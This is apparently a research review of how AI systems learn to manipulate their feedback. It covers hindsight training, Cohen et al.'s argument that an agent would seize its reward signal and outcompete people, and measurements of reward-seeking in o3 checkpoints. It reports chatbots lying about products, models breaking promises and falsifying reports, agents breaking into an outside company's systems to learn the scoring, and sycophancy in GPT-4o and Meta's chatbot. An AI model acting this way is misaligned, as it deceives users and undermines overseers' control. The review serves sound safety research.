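When trained on immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its ratings became almost perfect, while most shoppers ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. Feedback given in hindsight reversed this, even when the chatbot's own, less accurate model was the simulator.

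Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, 100 for each kind of training. Participants rated the service once after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
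| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those could not have told that one chatbot was misleading its users. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios and used pre-written chatbot replies, but the differences in the other measures were large.

Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings the evaluator's judgement closer to one based on all future consequences. If the evaluator sees N steps, later steps can change the comparison between two options by at most

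γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 for N = 0, about 3.1 for N = 10 and about 0.05 for N = 50. Harm that takes years to appear would therefore require either a very long simulation or a low weight on the distant future.

### Does hindsight remove the incentive?

Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulated outcome, because the world model produces it independently of what the assistant said. This is true for facts the assistant can't change. If the television lacks 8K resolution, claiming that it has it won't change the simulated television, and the shopper will find out.

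The assistant's words still affect which outcome is simulated, because the simulated shopper reads them before deciding what to buy. This resembles the loan task, where the agent learned to influence a frozen reader. The evaluator also remembers the conversation, so flattery could still raise the rating. People who bought nothing in the user study received no new information, so their second ratings couldn't penalise a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned a similar tactic when a filter blocked its more obvious lies.

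Part of the incentive to manipulate feedback also becomes an incentive to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the world model wrongly assumes that every television from one brand has 8K resolution, training would reward the assistant for recommending that brand, even though the assistant has done nothing to alter the simulator. The shopping task is only a light test of this problem, because simulating the result mostly means checking whether a product has a feature. The effects of medical or career advice would be much harder to simulate.

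Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce single-step problems such as sycophancy, but expect it to encourage multi-step cheating in more capable systems. They would rather use an overseer's foresight and deal with single-step problems by other means. The experiments don't settle this disagreement, because each method did well on the problem it was designed to solve. The shopping task mainly tests whether a chatbot misleads its user about a product, while MONA's environments test whether an early step sets up a later one.

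Hindsight also doesn't protect people whose preferences the assistant changes. Liang and colleagues' model keeps the user's preferences fixed, but Bob, the reluctant convert to conspiracy theories, would approve of his conversion in hindsight. A simulated evaluator could in principle judge the result by Bob's original preferences, if it could represent what he used to want. The shopping experiments don't show whether language models can do this reliably, because each shopper's requirements stay the same throughout.

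## Whether trained agents come to aim at their evaluator: the argument and the measurements

Most formal results about tampering concern agents that maximise a known score. Developers train a large neural network by adjusting its parameters until its outputs earn high reward, without writing in a score for it to maximise. The trained network might aim at reward, at completing tasks, or at nothing consistent. How far the formal results apply depends on which of these training tends to produce.

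### Why a planner might test its reward signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that an advanced agent that learns its goal from reward would probably take control of the reward signal. Their thought experiment assumes away most practical problems. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the number, as Cohen explained in the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

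Everything the agent has observed fits two hypotheses. Under the box hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box. Under the camera hypothesis, reward equals whatever number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, so past data cannot separate the hypotheses. The rest of the argument needs these premises:

1. The agent thinks up hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does, so it considers both.
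2. It understands the costs and benefits of gathering information and acts on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
5. An agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably find some way to control the signal.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

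Some invented numbers show how the second and fourth premises work together. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis only a 1% chance, the box usually shows 0.6, and 10,000 steps remain. Holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the lens takes ten steps and costs at most 6 in lost reward. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can then earn an extra 0.4 at almost every later step, so the expected gain from the test is about

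0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40.

The agent therefore runs the test. The card brings a reward of 1 because the reward comes through the camera, which refutes the box hypothesis. No observation could have refuted the opposite idea, that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers. An ordinary camera gives the agent the same opportunity as Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

The last two premises lead from a successful test to lasting control. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. More resources can always make its control of the signal slightly more secure. An agent whose only actions are chess moves doesn't meet the fifth premise, so the conclusion doesn't apply to it.

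A human overseer adds steps between the state of the world and the reward. Cohen's ultimate example of reinforcement learning is a person at a computer who reports how happy they are with the world. The agent could take its goal to be the state of the world, the person's opinion of it, the keys they press or the number in the computer's memory. An agent that aims at the person's opinion has a reason for user tampering. One that aims at the number in memory could leave that opinion alone, but it would have to stop the person from interfering.

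The argument depends most on the third premise. If past data fit several goals equally well, which one the agent adopts depends on which goals its learning method tends to produce, and the thought experiment doesn't establish which those are. Cohen and colleagues also discuss remedies, including imitation of people, risk aversion and myopia, and their concerns about each. Myopia removes the incentive to run a test in the example above, since an agent that counts only the next reward gives no weight to the later steps in which it could make up the reward lost by testing.

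### Whether reward becomes a goal

Also in 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* challenged the assumption that trained agents want reward. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would take the reward and skip the pizza.

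Turner objects that in policy-gradient training, reward only sets how strongly an update reinforces an action. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the action, which may have been aimed at getting pizza rather than reward. If the agent has never tampered with its reward, no update has strengthened tampering. An agent that cares about pizza and foresees that tampering would change its goals has a reason not to tamper, as the "foreseeing" agent does under present-objective scoring.

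Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Cohen and colleagues' agent instead plans by predicted reward, so its search targets reward by construction. There is still doubt about which reward it predicts, which is the issue in the third premise. A reward predictor trained only on untampered data might extrapolate from either the box or the camera.

Language models fall between the two cases. Developers often train them with policy gradients, a model-free method, but the resulting network can still plan. It can reason at length about the consequences of an answer, including what a grader (the process, usually automated, that scores the model's output) will check. Nothing in the training method prevents those plans from being about reward.

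Ordinary cheating does not by itself show that a trained agent aims at its evaluator. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-hacking (taking unintended actions that earn high reward) from reward-seeking (reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on the answer), and either can occur without the other.

| | Reasons about what earns reward | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended action | A model hard-codes the answers to a program's tests after concluding that this will score higher | A boat in a racing game circles to collect points and has no concept of reward |
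| Intended action | A model considers hard-coding the answers but refrains because a grader would probably notice | A model simply solves the task |

The two models in the bottom row produce the same output. They could behave differently if the grader disappeared or became easy to fool, so telling them apart requires an experiment that changes what each model predicts about its grader.

### What competence implies about a world model

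To aim at an evaluator, an agent needs some way to predict what the evaluator will reward. The theorem that general agents contain world models bears on whether an agent without an explicit planner would have one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove it under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes them fully.
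- The agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent accepts goals built from instructions such as "reach this state next" or "reach it eventually", which people can chain into sequences or offer as alternatives.
- For every goal of up to n steps in sequence, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

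The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a lever opens a door. The researcher asks the agent to choose between two goals: pull the lever 50 times and have the door open at most k times, or pull it 50 times and have it open more than k times. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches goals when k is around 15, its policy encodes that the lever opens the door about 30% of the time.

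If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the extracted one, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for a transition with probability 0.5 and about 0.02 for one with probability 0.01. The second bound is twice the probability itself, so the agent may have missed rare transitions altogether. For example, if an overseer has a 1% chance of reacting to a message in some exploitable way, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent knows about it.

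Richens and colleagues also prove that no such guarantee exists for agents that are optimal only for immediate goals. These agents need to rank their actions but don't need to know any probabilities. For example, an agent whose goal is to make someone smile immediately has to know that flattery works better than criticism, but not how often either succeeds. It may still have learned a detailed model of people, for instance from text, but its competence doesn't prove that it has.

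People don't fit the theorem's conditions well. It requires that every state be reachable from every other, but someone who discovers a deception doesn't return to not knowing about it. The theorem also concerns an agent's abilities rather than its aims, since whoever gives the instructions sets the goals. It lends some support to Cohen and colleagues' first premise, that an advanced agent can form good hypotheses about its surroundings, but none to their third.

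### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct measurement of aims so far comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Changing a reward-seeking model's belief about what the grader rewards should therefore change its behaviour.

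Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on invented memos, articles and textbooks that describe what various parties want but never how AI systems behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

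A single belief is also not enough. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts using them. It might be pleasing the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. The experiment therefore set the grader against another party:

1. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader G prefers a feature f and the developer D prefers its opposite.
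2. Another copy trains on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers record how often each one's output has the feature.

With R for that rate, the measure is

logit R(G prefers f, D opposes f) − logit R(G opposes f, D prefers f),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithmic scale keeps features comparable when a model already uses them almost always or almost never.

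Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from successive stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control because there is little reason to expect it to influence a coding model. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions.

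The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from the early to the late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader and changed comparatively little in the other pairings. The rise was clear in short Python problems and in a task about keeping promises, but weaker and more uncertain in two of the others.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise, and the log-odds gap calculated from those rates.

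| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before any of this fine-tuning. The checkpoint's promise-breaking fell sharply only when it learned that the grader valued honesty, and it then became honest against the leadership's wishes. This honesty is only as dependable as the grader. A similar gap appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

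### How much the measurement can bear

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose aims they had set themselves. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. In three other evaluations, the copy trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

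Another check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the Kimi model learned the cheating less thoroughly.

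Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations for the rise during o3's training and found none adequate. One was that a later checkpoint could absorb the documents better, which would magnify a preference for the grader that had been there all along. The flat results for the other pairings don't rule this out on their own, because a model with no preference would still score zero if it recalled the documents better. However, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

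Counts of what models write about graders show a smaller difference between the early and late checkpoints. In evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking, the two differed only slightly, reasoning openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and taking actions aimed at it in 39–42%. One possible reason is that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

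In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which automatic checks score the answers. Perhaps this training was too light or too narrow to produce the effect. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and fine-tuning repeatedly before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either no reward-seeking or a poor setup. For now, their result is good evidence about one run of o3, but only weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

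### How a trait spreads during training

A theory of how training selects traits could explain why some runs produce reward-seeking and others don't. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so that developers can address them.

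The basic accounting of selection is simple. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for responses that have a trait and 0 for the rest, let T be the trait's average frequency, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies a response's probability. Then

Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ = Cov(ωₜ, s).

If 20% of responses mention the grader and a step multiplies their probability by 1.2 on average, the covariance is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, and the trait's frequency rises to 24%. The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the reward, so mentions of the grader would spread just as fast if they merely tended to occur in careful answers. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking* kept the rewards fixed and changed only which responses carried the trait. The reward curves stayed the same while the trait curves differed.

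*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for the speed of the change. If a fraction π of responses show a behaviour and their reward is g standard deviations above the alternatives, the behaviour's log-odds L grow at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant of the training method. The report used a formula of this type to predict how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning, and found that a behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage together predicted better than its frequency alone. A behaviour that starts at 1% grows about 25 times more slowly than one at 50% with the same advantage.

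An invented example shows how, under the formula, varied training could favour reward-seeking. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which the model initially uses in 10% of its responses there, while it reasons about the grader in 1% of responses everywhere. Both give the same advantage. With a single environment, use of the trick grows about nine times faster, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the same total training is split across m environments, each trick is reinforced in only 1/m of it, while reasoning about the grader is reinforced throughout. With ten or more environments, reasoning about the grader therefore grows faster. If that reasoning started at 0.1% of responses instead, it would take about 90 environments.

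The earlier essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue for the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at first. If variety and the initial frequency of reward-seeking are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking becomes dominant and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line.

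Variety in training environments favours anything that works across them, though, including arithmetic and trying to do what the user asked. Where graders are accurate, honest effort and reward-seeking earn the same reward, so selection favours neither. Reward-seeking has an advantage where graders make mistakes that a model can predict, so the effect of variety should depend on how often that happens. Selection could also favour targets other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several closely related motivations are at least as plausible. Højmark and colleagues' measure would not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained.

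### From automated graders to people

In July 2026, AI agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test. The independent evaluator METR found in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Meinke regards the incident as reward-seeking, because training had surely never rewarded such a break-in directly. Wanting to know the scoring rule falls short of taking control of the score, but Cohen and colleagues' planner would also begin by gathering information.

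In these cases the evaluator is mostly software. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo, agrees that the grader in such models' reasoning is not a person showing approval or disapproval, and adds that it doesn't seem to be any other human authority. In coding environments, models search for an actual grading program. A model with this tendency has a reason to influence people only where it expects their judgement to determine its score. Models trained on simulated users' ratings did learn to target the vulnerable users, but reinforced habits could produce that behaviour without any reasoning about reward. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and note that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation.

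## Observation: feedback and influence in deployed systems

Recommenders and chatbots already learn from the clicks and ratings of hundreds of millions of people. Experiments on these users can show whether the incentive to manipulate feedback matters outside the laboratory, but the results are easy to overinterpret. They bear on three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

- Influence means that people think or act differently from how they would have without the system. A randomised experiment can show this.
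- Optimisation means that training, or a company's choice between versions, favoured a behaviour because of how people responded to it. To show this, researchers have to know what the developers scored, or compare the system with a version that had a different score.
- Planning means that the system predicted people's responses and acted as it did for that reason. The evidence would have to come from changing or reading those predictions.

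A feed could make its users more conservative because popular posts happen to lean that way, which would be influence without optimisation. Optimisation can also exploit reactions people already have, such as a liking for flattery, without changing anyone. Optimisation is user tampering only if the system later gains from the change in people's reactions.

### How Google measured what its ads did to people

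The clearest case of a company measuring this kind of gain comes from advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", which are lasting changes in how readily people click on search ads.

An ordinary experiment shows different ads to two groups and compares their clicks. That comparison mixes the appeal of the current ads with whatever earlier ads have taught people. Google's researchers separated the two by adding a period afterwards in which both groups saw the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. They also showed the new ads each day to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old ones. Comparing that sample with the group that had been seeing the new ads all along gave a daily measure of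 what that group had learned.

In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and O'Brien report on studies of ten changes to the ad system, each usually lasting about three months. People's readiness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. The main cause was the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked, including both the ad's relevance and the page it leads to.

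This example uses invented numbers to show how a short test can mislead. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 5% at once but eventually make people 8% less willing to click, with half of this loss occurring within 50 days. After two weeks, the extra ads still seem to raise clicks by 3.5%. The gain disappears after about 65 days, and in the long run clicks are 3.4% lower than before.

In 2011, Google used the results to change its ad-ranking function to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

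The experiments show that ads influenced users, and the new ranking function also shows a form of optimisation. Once an ad's score included its effect on people's later behaviour, the choice of ad could affect the score by changing the user's attitude. However, Google's staff did the planning when they ran the studies and built the forecasts into the function.

In this case the incentive favoured treating people better, because people who saw bad ads learned to stop clicking. YouTube similarly explored longer horizons to avoid clickbait. But the same incentive would favour treating people badly if that made them click more later. Google also measured average clicking across large groups, which is weak evidence of how the ads affected people's opinions or well-being.

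### Feed ranking and political attitudes

Outside researchers have run randomised experiments on social media feeds. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The main sample contains 4,965 people.

Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had these effects:

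- Engagement with X rose by 0.14 standard deviations.
- A combined index of views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.
- The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33.4% to 40.9%.
- Party allegiance, hostility between parties and well-being did not detectably change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on attitudes, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many people. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues cannot rule out that the difference arose because people who choose a chronological feed also react differently to new content. They suggest that an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram,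 which also found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, may have missed the effect of switching one on.

This is good evidence of influence, some of which outlasts the feed that caused it. The evidence of optimisation is weaker. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, as one would expect from a system that ranks by predicted engagement. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. A ranking rule that favours popular posts or a deliberate choice by the platform's owner could produce this tilt, even if changing users' opinions did not increase engagement. The experiment did not test whether becoming more conservative made users more active.

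The large trial of alternative rankings by Stray and colleagues comes closer to answering that question, because it measured both polarisation and time spent on the platforms. Together, the five algorithms lowered an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has widened by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades.

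With the new feeds, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If hostile users were much more valuable to platforms, it might have fallen on all three, so this is weak evidence against the idea that platforms must polarise people to keep them engaged. The evidence is weak because hostility changed so little that even a strong link with engagement would have been hard to detect. Time spent also depended on how much people liked the new posts, whether or not the posts had changed them.

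Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the new algorithms, and the trial found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side. Training a recommender on these reports might therefore have favoured the original feeds. The trial changed only desktop feeds, and the polarisation result was significant at the 5% level but was one of ten planned outcomes, so its exact size should be treated with caution.

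### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

People can sometimes learn more about a chatbot from the company's own account than from an outside experiment. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

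According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change's contribution.

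The checks before release failed in different ways.

- Evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

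OpenAI released the model because the company gave users' reactions more weight than testers' doubts. User approval therefore influenced the outcome twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to choose the new version. The second step resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, which could reward behaviour that each learner's training did not. Even if thumbs-up ratings were removed from the reward, user approval would still influence which version was chosen.

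OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase in which volunteers could give feedback before a release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

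As with clickbait, a longer horizon could discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it could also give the system more to gain from changing users. OpenAI's accounts contain no data on which effect is larger.

The episode is fairly good evidence that optimising for approval can make a deployed model more sycophantic, but it is no evidence that the model planned to please anyone. OpenAI's accounts do not cover how the update affected users' opinions or their later ratings.

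### Training on hearts

Meta published a much more controlled test of the same kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Han, Chen and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, meaning whether someone is still using the chatbot in the second week. New users whose share of replies marked with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention.

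The method has three steps.

1. A reward model learns from a million past replies to predict whether a reply will get a heart.
2. The language model writes four replies to a prompt. The reward model scores them, and training reinforces the best one.
3. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety do the same on other prompts, so that hearts are not the only goal.

The reward model is a small world model of the overseer. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

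Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. In the training data, people often left a heart as a conversation ended, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

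If the additional goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone.

About one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so a million prompts yield roughly 1,000 hearts at baseline and 1,280 with the highest weight. Han and colleagues' significance test treats every prompt as independent, but the same user can send many, so the true uncertainty is larger than they calculate. The 28% increase would very probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the 9.7% increase, with a p-value of 0.034, might not.

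This is stronger evidence of optimisation than the GPT-4o episode, because the three versions otherwise had the same training. It also suggests that the chatbot wasn't planning far ahead. A system trying to collect as many hearts as possible over a whole conversation would have little reason to end it early. Training scored each reply separately, so a goodbye could earn a heart with no penalty for ending the conversation.

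Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot changed its users. They suggest retention and trust as signals for future training, but warn that retention is harder to predict. Training on retention would remove the reward for saying goodbye too early, but it would also reward the chatbot for anything that brings people back, including dependence on it.

### What flattery does to people, and to their ratings

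Researchers can test whether flattery both changes people and earns their approval by controlling how sycophantic a chatbot is. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 language models with human advice-givers. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. They sided with the writer 51% of the time on a set of Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

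They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set either to affirm users or not to. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a 9% increase in its rated quality. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, participants' judgements did not differ significantly by whether the style was warm or neutral, or by whether they were told that the advice came from a person.

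One conversation can therefore affect someone's judgement and raise their rating at the same time. The experiment doesn't establish that the first effect causes the second. People might like being affirmed whether or not it convinces them, in which case a chatbot trained on their ratings would change their judgement only as a side effect. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions right after the conversation, not whether they later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

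A later study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), found less influence on opinions but a similar pattern in ratings. It compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

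In one experiment, 200 people discussed public policies with one of the versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the default, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the default. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with the help of one of the versions, and the choice of version had no detectable effect on the quality of the emails.

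Neither sycophantic version earned significantly higher ratings than the default. Training this model on satisfaction would probably discourage the accuracy-first manner but add little flattery to the default. But with about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. The instructions also changed both the chatbot's tone and its willingness to disagree, so people may have objected to how it corrected them rather than to the corrections themselves.

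The studies may have found different effects on opinions because they covered different subjects. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own conduct, where most have a stake in being right, while Naveed and Fain asked about content moderation, plastic bans and the four-day week. In both studies the researchers chose how the chatbot behaved, so the results show how it influenced people and how they rated it, but not how much flattery ordinary training produces.

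### The international assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers this evidence in a wider review of manipulation. It concludes that current methods such as RLHF "may reward models for manipulating users" and so unintentionally make their outputs more manipulative. Training a model directly on whether it convinced people makes it more persuasive. The report also cites several studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, fostered dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

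The assessment is more reserved about effects outside the laboratory, where it finds little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or works better than manipulation by people. Much of that evidence concerns deliberate campaigns, such as political influence operations, whose failure to spread is weak evidence about a chatbot that millions of people consult by choice. The cautious "may" about feedback training seems right for the general claim, but the Meta experiment supports a firmer version of the narrower claim that training on users' reactions can teach a model to exploit them.

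None of the remedies in the review has strong support. Rewarding truthful answers can teach a model subtler deception, and labelling content as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation. Training models to promote users' well-being requires developers to choose between what people want in the moment and what they would want on reflection, a choice that Carroll and colleagues' objectives also leave open.

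### What outsiders cannot see

Outside researchers can measure influence without a company's help, as Gauthier and colleagues did. Establishing optimisation from outside is much harder, because three facts are usually hidden.

A deployed system's incentive to influence its users depends partly on its objective, its time horizon and its user model. The objective is not always fully disclosed. Han and colleagues published the weights on their reward models, but OpenAI did not say how much weight thumbs-up ratings had carried in the GPT-4o update. The horizon matters because scoring each reply, predicting tonight's viewing and targeting next month's retention create different incentives, even if the resulting systems look alike for a while. The user model matters both for what it predicts about people and for whether it learns from data that the system's earlier choices had already shaped. All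 three can change without notice. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can alter its algorithm in the middle of a study without the researchers knowing.

A useful disclosure would therefore include what the score counts, with what weights and over what period, and how the company chooses between versions. The GPT-4o update shows that a company can use user approval to decide whether to launch a model as well as to train it. With these facts, researchers could apply the path test. If the test does not rule out the incentive, they would need experiments to find out whether the incentive matters.

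The first experiment could follow the design of Google's ad study. A company would randomly assign people to two versions of a feed or chatbot for several months, then give everyone the same version and keep measuring their opinions and their clicks or ratings. If one group's opinions had shifted and its members now gave more clicks or higher ratings to identical content, the shift in opinions would probably have improved the feedback the system receives. To be more confident that opinions caused the difference, the researchers would also have to hold users' habits and followed accounts constant.

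A second experiment would test whether systems learn to exploit that gain in training. The company would train two systems on the same data, one scored by people's actual later responses and the other by a prediction of how they would have responded with their original preferences. If only the first system learned to shift opinions, the incentive would explain the difference. Meta's three versions come close to this design, but they varied the weight on hearts, not whether the chatbot could benefit from changing the people who gave the hearts. To avoid deliberately manipulating anyone's politics, a company could run the test on something harmless, such as a taste for one kind of music.

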